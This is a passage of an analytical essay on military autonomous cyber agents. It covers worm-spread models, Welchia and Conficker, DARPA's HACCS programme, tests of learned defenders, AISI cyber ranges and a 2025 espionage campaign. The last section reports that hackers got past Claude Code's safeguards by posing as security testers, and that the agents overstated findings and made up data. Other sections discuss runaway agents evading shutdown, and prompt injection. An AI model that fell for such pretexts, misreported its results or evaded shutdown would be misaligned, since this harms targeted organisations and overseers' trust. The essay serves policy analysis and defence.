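Fixed-rule bots can interfere with each other, but only agents that plan can make agreements. The number of relationships to watch also grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred. Tyugu fears "unwanted coalitions". He imagines a scenario in 2045 in which attacking agents, apparently from several countries, combine and a conflict begins that no government ordered. *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012), an AFP report, records that he repeated the warning of a conflict started by agents in his talk.

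The story depends on agents having desires of their own, and Tyugu calls such outcomes possible rather than likely. A milder version requires only that agents pursue their assigned task by means nobody wanted. Help Net Security notes that AI agents with no instruction to attack anything have already broken into the company Hugging Face.

He suggests that an agent might destroy itself if it receives no message from its commanders for some time, but this remedy conflicts with the reasons for building agents. An enemy could remove every defending agent from a vehicle by jamming its radio for long enough. An attacking agent in an air-gapped network would receive no messages from the start, so the rule would amount to a time limit. A time limit is still worth having because, if the deletion works, it ends the agent's activity whatever the agent has misinterpreted.

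### Benevolent viruses and the military exception

The dispute over self-copying programs is older. According to *Are There Good Viruses?*, an online account of the dispute, the computer scientist Fred Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus and had not paid out. Bontchev collected the objections to such viruses in his 1994 paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*

Six of Bontchev's objections are technical. The sender cannot control where a beneficial virus goes, and security software cannot easily tell it from hostile code. It uses memory and processing time. Any bug spreads with every copy, and the sender cannot call it back. The virus may not suit every machine it reaches, and an ordinary program could do the same job without copying itself. Four more objections are legal or ethical: the virus changes people's data without permission, they may lose the manufacturer's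 support for the altered software, an attacker can misuse the virus, and it gives virus writers an excuse. The last two are that users lose trust in their machines and that the word "virus" already frightens them. Bontchev did not reject the idea altogether, but set conditions for a beneficial virus and proposed a model that he thought realistic.

Kott replied to this kind of criticism in 2018, though he cited a later critic. He argued that most of the concerns do not apply in a military environment. Like his NATO group, he also argued that the agent would copy itself only between friendly machines and that its risks must be weighed against the harm from the enemy.

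The reply answers Bontchev's objections about permission, ownership and public fear well, since an army owns its computers and can order soldiers to accept what runs on them. It answers his technical objections less well. A bug is no easier to recall from military machines, and a vehicle's small processor has less capacity to spare. Recognizing a trusted agent and preventing its misuse may be harder in war, when the enemy has good reason to imitate or capture one. Kott partly agrees with the critics who question whether copying is necessary, because he expects people to install the agent beforehand and the agent to copy itself only in exceptional cases.

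His reply also covers only defence. It does not justify ECHOTRIBBLE, because an attacking agent enters machines whose owners have not authorised it. The objection that administrators could install the program by hand does not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, though, because an attacker cannot ask the enemy's administrators to do so.

The reply is reasonable for a vehicle's own computers, because the same force takes the risk and gets the protection, but it is harder to apply to a shared network. An allied headquarters can consent too, but it has to do so in advance, with a list of machines and permitted actions, and its officers may judge the risks differently. When civilians share the network, a commander may weigh the risks wrongly by leaving out their losses. Suppose malware on a shared server will do 4 units of damage to a brigade, while isolating the server will do 1 unit to the brigade and 5 to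 a hospital. A commander who counts only the brigade's losses will isolate the server, doing 6 units of damage to prevent 4. Kott expects a brigade's devices to interact with those of the surrounding population, "willingly or unwillingly", so he cannot treat this as a rare case. Allowing the agent to copy itself only to friendly machines would not protect the hospital, because the harm comes from what the agent does on a machine it was allowed to enter.

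### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point now make a version of the case for restraint. They use the term "control deficit" for the widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. Their paper organises judgements drawn from the literature and three months of weekly expert discussions, and contains no new measurements.

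The deficit has four dimensions. Agents perform unreliably and have new technical weaknesses such as prompt injection, operators do not trust decisions they cannot explain, few rules cover agents that plan and adapt, and the same tools could help attackers and escalate conflicts. Each problem makes the next worse. Operators do not trust an agent that fails unpredictably, so their organisation delays using it. Without experience of its use, officials write rules that are too strict or too loose. Weak rules do little to keep the technology from adversaries, and once adversaries have it, defenders feel pressure to field agents before the original faults are fixed.

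Some of the technical evidence is dated because it concerns models from 2025, but the problem of separating orders from data remains. The loop is also less closed than the paper suggests, because Army Cyber Command is gaining experience by letting agents search its own network while people check their work. This can build trust and inform rules without a full release. The claim that adversaries "face no comparable constraints" needs more support, since Chinese and Russian commanders also have reason to want agents that follow orders.

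The paper also mentions a rule for limiting damage when someone takes over an agent. An agent should not have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions all at once. Most agents that armed forces want would break this rule. A defending agent reads logs that an intruder may have altered, handles the force's own data and can cut connections. An attacking agent works entirely among untrusted content and may carry secret details of its target. To follow the rule, a commander would have to remove one of the three, most plausibly by requiring a person to approve consequential actions.

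### ECHOTRIBBLE's critics

The experts who criticised ECHOTRIBBLE were mostly worried about what the agents would do between launch and target. Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security firm, asked what path such an agent would take. Tom's Hardware quotes his example of an American water utility, which the agent might disable on its way because the adversary had set up a command post in the utility's computers. The Army's answer in the documents is to use predefined triggers, but a trigger that describes the target does little to control the route. In Anderson's example, the trigger might even fire correctly, since the adversary's command post really is there. Human hackers also pass through civilian systems, but they can notice that a computer runs water pumps and ask before going further.

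William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, doubts that an agent would notice when it should not act. He says armies trust a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition because the corporal knows enough about the world to sense this, and that publicly available AI does not. His comparison leaves out training, supervision by a sergeant and the threat of court martial, which also restrain the corporal. Training and supervision might restrain agents too, and Army Cyber Command already trains and watches its defensive agents before it trusts them with more. An agent inside an enemy's network is harder to supervise because it reports as little as possible.

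### What restraint would allow

Few of these writers ask for a total ban.

| Source | Would allow | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tyugu | Intelligent weapons for attack and defence | Known platforms, simple commands, strict constraints, careful tests |
| Dotterrer and colleagues | Attacks by agents with a person directing the mission; agents that assist human defenders | More realistic training and explainable decisions before agents defend live networks alone |

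A March 2026 policy report on highly autonomous agents, on which Just Security's article is based, would also allow both uses. It recommends requiring high-level authorisation and a written risk assessment for dangerous attacks, and keeping agents away from civilian targets, critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems. According to the report, early agents are unlikely to escape their owners for good, because a runaway agent would have to find its own computing power and evade everyone trying to shut it down. The report nevertheless recommends having safeguards ready before agents can do this, and acknowledges that kill switches and similar devices are still immature.

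Dubber and Lazar are more alarmed in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that agents able to copy themselves throughout cyberspace are harder to contain than any physical weapon. They want measures against the spread of such weapons and fallbacks that work without computers, but they too would use AI for defence.

Surprisingly, Dotterrer and colleagues would let agents attack sooner than they would let them defend on their own. They reason that an attacking agent can be useful for one narrow task under a person's direction, while a defender has to work continuously on a live network and may disrupt its own side. This order reflects how ready each kind of agent is for use. Ranking them by possible harm to outsiders would probably reverse it, since a force can confine a defender to machines it owns.

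US policy is moving away from restraint. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt agents rapidly for both defence and disruption, Just Security reports. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, said in October that the Army cannot "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", according to MeriTalk, since adversaries will use it whatever the rules are. This is a strong argument for building defensive agents, but a much weaker one for releasing an attacking agent that nobody can supervise, because an enemy's recklessness does not make that agent less likely to hit a water utility.

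## How fast code spreads and how fast defence must answer

Whether defenders need agents in order to respond fast enough depends on how fast hostile code spreads and how soon it does harm. A simple epidemic model gives figures for the spread.

### A model and a real worm

Let *N* be the number of machines a worm can infect and *I* the number it has infected so far. Let *b* be the number of new machines that each infected machine reaches per second at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. New infections per second are then

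d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*).

The bracket is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. At first it is close to one, and the number of infections doubles every ln 2 ÷ *b* seconds, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Later, more and more attempts hit machines that already have the worm, so growth slows and eventually stops.

Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which makes the growth rate *b* about 0.082 per second. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000, roughly the number Slammer infected, after a little over 16 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes. When the model includes the slowdown as uninfected machines run out, it gives 133 infected machines after one minute, 14,400 after two and 72,700 after three. It reaches 90% of the total after 2.7 minutes.

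The real Slammer worm took longer. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The model matched the measurements very well until the infected machines had used up the capacity of their own networks. After about three minutes the worm was sending 55 million probes a second across the Internet, only about a fifth of what 72,700 machines would have sent at their early average of 4,000 a second each. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble at an emergency call centre.

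The same figures show where *b* comes from. Slammer sent probes to random addresses among the Internet's roughly 4.3 billion. If 75,000 machines were vulnerable, about one probe in 57,000 would reach a vulnerable machine. An infected machine sending 4,000 probes a second would therefore cause about 0.07 new infections a second, giving a doubling time of about ten seconds. That is close to the measured 8.5 seconds, and more than 75,000 machines may have been vulnerable.

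For a worm that searches at random, *b* therefore rises and falls with the number of vulnerable machines. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited six months earlier. If administrators had installed it on nine in ten of the machines that caught the worm, the doubling time would have been 85 seconds, and the worm would have needed 18 minutes to infect half of the remaining 7,500. Patching on that scale would have protected more machines than any reaction on the day could have.

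### How quickly a defender has to act

Suppose that software cuts every infected machine off from the network *τ* seconds after infection. In the early phase each machine infects *b* others per second, so it infects *bτ* others before the software isolates it. If *bτ* is less than one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The limit is

*τ* = 1/*b*,

which for Slammer is 12.3 seconds. NATO's imaginary agent Blue-17, which took nearly 12 seconds to divert the malware, would have been only just fast enough.

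People responded too slowly to contain Slammer. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the networks without limiting the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. They concluded that worm defences had to be automatic. A year earlier, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) had warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that attackers could rapidly take control of vast numbers of machines.

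The conclusion holds for a worm as fast as Slammer. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected more machines, but the number infected doubled only every 37 minutes because each copy had to wait for replies from the addresses it tried. The time limit for responding to it was 53 minutes, which a well-organised team of people might have met, at least while few machines were infected.

An automatic block must also avoid stopping legitimate traffic. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because its traffic was distinctive and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that the filters could have done more harm than the worm if it had travelled with ordinary web traffic. The 12-second limit also assumes that the software watches every vulnerable machine. If half the machines lack it, the worm can still spread among them.

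Most intruders are slower than Slammer but much faster than they used to be. According to Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026), criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to others, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike, which collected the figures, reports that the average speed rose 65% from the previous year, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. An analyst who reacts in 20 minutes would beat the average intruder but not the fastest ones. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it benefits from reports that intruders are getting faster.

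Defenders often take far longer than 20 minutes to notice a break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the firm's investigations of break-ins during 2025, puts the median time before discovery at 14 days. These were mostly commercial networks, and a noisy worm would attract attention sooner than a careful intruder.

Mandiant also reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and a second group's gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is a weaker argument for machine speed than it seems, because the main reason for the drop is that the groups now cooperate. The first installs the second's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access later. Defenders have still lost the hours they once had to deal with a minor alert.

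### Sending a worm after a worm

A defender who cannot isolate machines in time might release a counter-worm. Suppose it spreads at the same rate *b* as the hostile worm, and that each keeps whatever machine it reaches first. With *H* hostile copies and *C* copies of the counter-worm, the equations are

d*H*/d*t* = *bH*(1 − (*H* + *C*)/*N*)

d*C*/d*t* = *bC*(1 − (*H* + *C*)/*N*).

When a hostile worm and a counter-worm grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays fixed after the counter-worm's launch. At Slammer's speed, the hostile worm has 11.5 copies after 30 seconds. A counter-worm that starts then from one machine ends up with 1 in 12.5 machines, or 8%, and the hostile worm keeps the other 92%.

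| Delay before launch | Hostile copies at launch | Final share, starting from one machine | Final share, starting from 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.3 | 31% | 99.8% |
| 30 seconds | 11.5 | 8% | 99% |
| 60 seconds | 133 | 0.7% | 88% |
| 120 seconds | 14,370 | 0.007% | 6.5% |

Starting from 1,000 machines gives a self-copying program the equivalent of an 85-second head start. An army can do this on its own network by installing the program beforehand. But if it can install the program on 1,000 machines, it can probably install it on most of the others too, leaving few for the program to copy itself to.

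The result changes completely if the counter-worm can also take over machines that the hostile worm already holds. Its growth gains a term *bCH*/*N*, the rate at which its copies find infected machines, and the equation becomes

d*C*/d*t* = *bC*(1 − *C*/*N*).

*H* has dropped out, so the counter-worm spreads as if its rival did not exist and eventually takes over every machine, however late it starts. If the counter-worm starts 30 seconds late, the hostile worm peaks at 56% of the machines about two and a half minutes after its own release and falls below 10% about 45 seconds later. On average, a machine spends about 31 seconds under the hostile worm's control.

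Without takeover, a defender that starts late loses machines. With takeover it loses time instead, and the harm depends on what the hostile worm does in that time. A worm that only generates traffic does little lasting harm in half a minute, but one that erases disks or sends a false order may do lasting harm within a second.

The takeover must also work in only one direction. If the hostile worm can take machines back at the same rate, the two new terms cancel and the ratio is fixed again, as it was when neither worm could displace the other. A hostile worm could patch the flaw it used to enter, and the counter-worm would then need another way in. The equations also leave out network capacity. Slammer's copies were already competing for bandwidth after three minutes, and a counter-worm would have had to travel over the same congested links.

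### The cure that reached the US Navy

A real counter-worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), got onto a military network in August 2003. On 11 August a worm called Blaster had begun to spread through a flaw in Windows, 26 days after Microsoft published a repair, as ACM Queue recounts. Welchia followed a week later and used the same flaw. According to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, it tried to remove Blaster from each machine and then install Microsoft's repair. In the model's terms, it could displace its rival. It would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

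The Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which then served almost 97,000 users, did not need this help because its antivirus software recognised Blaster and had kept it out. But the software did not recognise Welchia, and the Navy had not yet installed the patch after a month of testing. Earlier patches had caused trouble, so the network's managers tested each one before sending it to thousands of machines. "We were erring on the side of caution," Capt. Chris Christopher, one of the managers, says in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), though he wished they had installed the patch two days earlier.

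Welchia struck at 3:05 in the afternoon and affected only the unclassified part of the network, according to a Navy statement in Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). Each copy sent out many short test messages to find other machines, and together these filled the links. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), Christopher calls this "an unintentional denial-of-service attack". Nextgov's *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet* (2003) reports that the lack of capacity made it hard to send out the antivirus update that would have stopped the worm. Users had intermittent or no access to email, the web and shared files, but programs on their own computers still worked.

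Accounts differ on the extent of the damage. Route Fifty reported that web services had nearly stopped on 50,000 computers, a little over half the network. Kennedy, in *Navy command engages in info warfare campaign*, wrote that the worm disrupted about two thirds of roughly 100,000 computers. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, a message to a security mailing list, gave a second-hand report that three quarters of the network was unusable. Perhaps the figures measure different kinds of disruption. Welchia probably affected at least half of the network, but these accounts don't establish that it shut the network down.

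The Navy had contained the worm by Wednesday morning, two days after the first antivirus update appeared. On Thursday about 5,000 computers were still affected, some of them at small sites that technicians had to visit, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003). By Friday the network was about 95% operational. *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak* (French, 2003) reports that officials credited the recovery to their ability to send software to every workstation from the centre. An ordinary update from the network's owners thus did what Welchia was meant to do, but too late to prevent the outage.

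Weaver, who had also studied Slammer, thought the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That goes somewhat too far, because nobody had designed Welchia for the Navy's network or limited its traffic. A military counter-worm could send far fewer messages, although it would then spread more slowly. If it doubled every ten minutes, it would take about 2.7 hours to spread from one machine to 75,000. That is far too slow against Slammer if neither worm can displace the other, but much faster than the two days the Navy needed. Bontchev's objection that an ordinary program could do the same job is stronger, since the Navy could already update its machines centrally.

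### Conficker and agent.btz

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, also used a Windows flaw that already had a patch. In January 2009 an outbreak at Britain's Ministry of Defence reached computers on Royal Navy ships. The same month, the worm got into the French navy's internal network, and the navy disconnected the network to stop it. French press reports claimed that some Rafale fighters could not take off for a time because their crews could not download flight plans. Disconnecting the network probably caused much of the disruption. An agent that disconnected it within a second would have caused the same loss of service sooner, unless it had found a smaller part to isolate.

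The worm agent.btz depended on people to carry it. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the worm spread through US Central Command's classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, publicly disclosed the breach in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence service. The Pentagon banned removable drives, and according to press reports, the clean-up took about 14 months. It is not publicly known how much data the worm stole.

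A worm on flash drives can spread only as fast as people move the drives between machines. If the number of infected machines hypothetically doubled every week, the worm would need ten weeks to reach 1,000 machines, and defenders would have ten days to isolate each infected machine instead of 12 seconds. The Pentagon's problem was that nobody saw the worm in time, and faster reactions would have helped very little until somebody did.

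### Cleaning machines that belong to others

Central updates do not help when the infected machines belong to somebody else. Attackers often assemble botnets, large groups of hijacked devices controlled together, from home routers, cameras and office computers in neutral countries. DARPA's Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) programme planned to send agents into the networks containing such devices to disable the malware, even if the owners did not know it was there.

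The programme's manager described the plan to companies in July 2017. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (HACCS) (Keromytis, 2017) listed Welchia among earlier attempts and called such operations feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe". HACCS would first find infected networks and identify the devices in them, then use known flaws to insert an agent. The agent would move through the network to the infected device and disable the malware under rules that the developers had checked mathematically.

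The targets for its three 16-month phases were ambitious:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's Internet addresses examined | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy of finding botnets and identifying networks | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Simulated networks in which the agent must work | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the agent's code formally verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |

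These targets concern scale and precision. The plan called for measuring how quickly the system found a way through a network, but set no target time. If 95% accuracy applied to each address separately, covering 80% of 4.3 billion addresses would produce about 170 million errors. Some would be harmless, such as a missed botnet, but others would send agents into healthy networks. Keromytis told the companies to keep side effects small and to measure any they could not avoid. He left military doctrine and legal authority outside the programme's scope.

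In July 2020 DARPA official Highnam told reporters that cyber operations required AI because of their speed, and Janes (2020) described HACCS as making good progress. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its page states the aims but no results, so there is no public evidence of how well the agents worked.

American authorities have removed malware from private computers with a court's permission and without self-spreading agents, an early example being the Coreflood case of 2011. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted hidden access programs from hundreds of email servers, about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks. In January 2025 the department announced the removal of PlugX, a spying program it attributed to hackers working for China, from about 4,200 American computers. Investigators used PlugX's own self-delete command and had obtained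 the first warrant in August 2024.

These operations took weeks or months. They suited malware that stays idle until it receives commands, and investigators had time to test the removal command before they sent it. Against a worm like Slammer, a warrant would have come long after the worm had infected the last vulnerable machine. A judge cannot review each removal at that speed, but might approve in advance the conditions under which an agent could act.

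### Intruders who are in no hurry

Many of the intruders that matter most to armed forces are spies, and they are getting slower. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes a split in 2025 between criminals who wanted immediate results and spies who wanted to stay. Mandiant's median time before discovery was 14 days overall but 122 days in espionage cases. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives its users lasting access, went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

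Faster reactions barely help a defender facing such an intruder. If discovery takes 122 days and the response another hour, an agent that responds in one second shortens the episode by about 0.03%. An agent that searches continually and finds the intruder after 12 days shortens it by 90%. Mandiant adds that many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so when they find an intruder who entered 393 days ago, they no longer have the record of how he got in. They could solve this without AI by keeping the logs longer.

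Speed matters again if the spy decides to attack. Once the GRU's hackers began sending commands to Viasat's modems, the defenders had only until the last command was sent to stop them. Before that, they had the whole time the hackers were inside the network, and a slow search could have been enough to find them.

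## What current agents can do in tests and real intrusions

A fast response helps only if it is correct. Most of the evidence on how well agents choose responses comes from contests and simulated networks. An early, well-known example is DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which convinced Lt. Gen. Cardon that such programs could help run cyber operations.

### Seven machines in Las Vegas

More than 100 American entrants registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, according to USENIX (2018), and DARPA picked seven for the final. An air gap cut the finalists' computers off from outside help. The systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair their own copies and show that they could exploit their opponents' copies. DARPA's official archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in about nine hours on 4 August.

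The scoring multiplied a system's other results by the availability of its programs, so a repair that doubled the rest of the score but left the program working only half the time gained nothing. Communications of the ACM gives 270,042 points for the winner, Mayhem, and 262,036 for the runner-up, and reports that less than 11% separated first from last. Yet Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was receiving data too slowly, as fuzyll (2016) noted in *the only winning move*, an analysis of the contest's data. Every repair risked reducing availability, so doing nothing probably lost few points. It would do far more harm on a network where an intruder was still active.

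Mayhem then played 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. It finished last with 72,047 points, just behind the next team's 73,368 but far behind the winners' 113,555, according to the organisers' final table (LegitBS, 2016). At times it had been ahead of some human teams.

The human competitors had switched to the machines' format so that Mayhem could take part. The programs ran on a special operating system that accepts only seven kinds of request from a program, while an ordinary one accepts hundreds. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, called the result a "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed (DARPA, 2016). That description is fair for finding and repairing flaws in small programs, but no contestant had to work out which machine on a network carried a brigade's orders, or whether disconnecting it would do more harm than the intruder would.

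### Learning to defend a simulated network

Researchers have tried to teach programs this kind of judgement with reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. The defender, called blue, plays many games against a scripted attacker, called red, on a simulated network. At each step blue sees some alerts and picks an action, such as examining a machine, removing a suspicious program, wiping and restoring the machine, or blocking traffic. The simulator then returns a reward *r*, usually zero or negative. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average total over a game of *T* steps:

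*G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T.

At first blue acts almost at random. After a batch of games, the training program compares the score that followed each action with what blue usually achieves from the same position. If blue usually loses 60 points from that position and lost only 45 this time, the difference is +15. The program makes an action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. The most common method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much one batch can change the policy, so a few lucky games do not ruin it.

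Researchers from defence laboratories in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have set a series of public contests for such defenders, called the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, a 2023 paper, describes small office networks in the first two contests and a drone network in the third. In the second, 13 machines stood between the red (attacking) agent and one important server.

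In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) trained defenders for this network over 100,000 games of 100 steps each. They then tested the defenders under changed conditions without retraining them, and also tested Cardiff, the contest's earlier winner. Scores closer to zero are better, and a defender that chose actions at random scored about −2,000.

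| Defender | Original score | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | −54.57 | Red idles half the time | Up to 1,982% worse |
| King and colleagues' fixed-size model | −57.30 | Same machines, listed in another order | −1,950.72 |
| King and colleagues' flexible model | −60.14 | Same machines, listed in another order | Less than 2% different |

Cardiff consists of two specialists, each trained against one scripted attacker, and a rule for deciding which attacker it faces. A slower attacker made it choose the wrong specialist. The fixed-size model had in effect memorised positions in a list, so it did hardly better than chance after the list was reordered. The flexible model treats the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines, and applies the same learned rule to every point. It can therefore defend a network of a different size, although it had trouble when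 the researchers added eight users' machines at once. King and his co-authors have ties to Cybermonic, a company that builds such defenders, but they published their code.

Kott wanted a vehicle's defensive agent to learn from a handful of examples, but these agents needed 100,000 simulated attacks. He also expected the enemy to change methods, and a change as small as a pause defeated one of the winners.

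### The fourth CAGE challenge

The fourth challenge models a segmented military network in which five blue agents each defend a part. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, presents it as a test of whether teams of learning agents can protect networks too large for one agent. The simulator changes the layout for every game, giving each segment one to six servers and three to ten users' machines. Blue loses points when users cannot work or reach their services, and when red completes a damaging action.

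King and colleagues' flexible model beat every other learning agent but came fifth, behind entries with hand-written rules. The organisers found that most of the other learning agents did badly because they could not adapt to the changing layout.

Learned defenders have since improved. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) split the job between a high-level policy and subordinate ones, and their best version scored −129.53, compared with −193.68 for an earlier defender, KEEP. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran both again in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and got −131.34 and −191.34, so the published scores are reproducible, but it is less clear how to interpret them.

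Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses, or about 78 restores in a 500-step game. It also explains most of the gap between the two defenders, because Singh and colleagues' agents restore about half as often. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restores were correct. The simulator deducts the same point for a needless restore of any machine, but on a brigade's network the harm would depend on whether the machine was a clerk's computer or the server directing the artillery.

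The scores also depend on a predictable enemy. Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher attacker by hand that takes full control of a machine faster and keeps returning to machines it already holds to do damage. Against this attacker, losses rose about sixfold both for KEEP, from 187 to 1,116 points, and for Singh and colleagues' defender, from 136 to 843. In *Trident* (2026), a fairly small language model trained to plan the attacks reduced the defenders' scores by 628% on average and learned to avoid decoys.

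Better information would have prevented much of this damage. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that was always given the list of machines red held and ordered restores accordingly. This recovered 67% of KEEP's extra losses and 59% of the other defender's. No real defender has that information, but the result suggests that the agents lose partly because they misjudge where the intruder is, so better sensors might help them as much as better training.

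The same training procedure can also produce agents of very different quality. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its published procedure, and the resulting agents' average scores ranged from −190 to −317. Officials certifying such a defender for a warship would therefore have to test the particular agent they mean to install.

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses this way. Existing automatic responses follow fixed scripts. The agents that now search the Pentagon's network appear to use language models instead, and the Army has not published scores that would allow a comparison.

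### Attacking an undefended range

The most systematic public tests of attacking agents come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and needs to complete 32 steps for a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

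In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

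With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of progress. It includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. The April version never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

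Neither range had defenders, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents a company that does sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research sections are separate, its machines have automatic protection, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken control of the research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had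 failed every time.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

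However, the conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No human or AI responded to alerts. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well on the range. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords.

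Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points seem right. The attack advocates' most important premise was that software could find its own route through a network nobody had mapped for it. These runs support that premise far better than any earlier evidence, because nobody had planted a route for the models to find.

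### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented use of AI agents by a state's hackers is an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got past the agent's safeguards by pretending to be security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the ten days after it noticed the campaign, it closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

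Anthropic estimated that people did only 10 to 20% of the work. They chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from examining a network to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. By the definitions used here, the agents were autonomous between these decisions and had a human in the loop at each one. An agent in an air-gapped headquarters could not have asked for these approvals.

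The agents also made mistakes that a human hacker would rarely make. They often overstated their findings and sometimes made up data. For example, they reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check every result. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders doubted Anthropic's claim that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work in the attack. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported their objections, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* names the security specialist Dan Tentler among the sceptics. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which only it could see. The company also benefits from a reputation for powerful models, although reporting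 that its product helped spies may not be good publicity.

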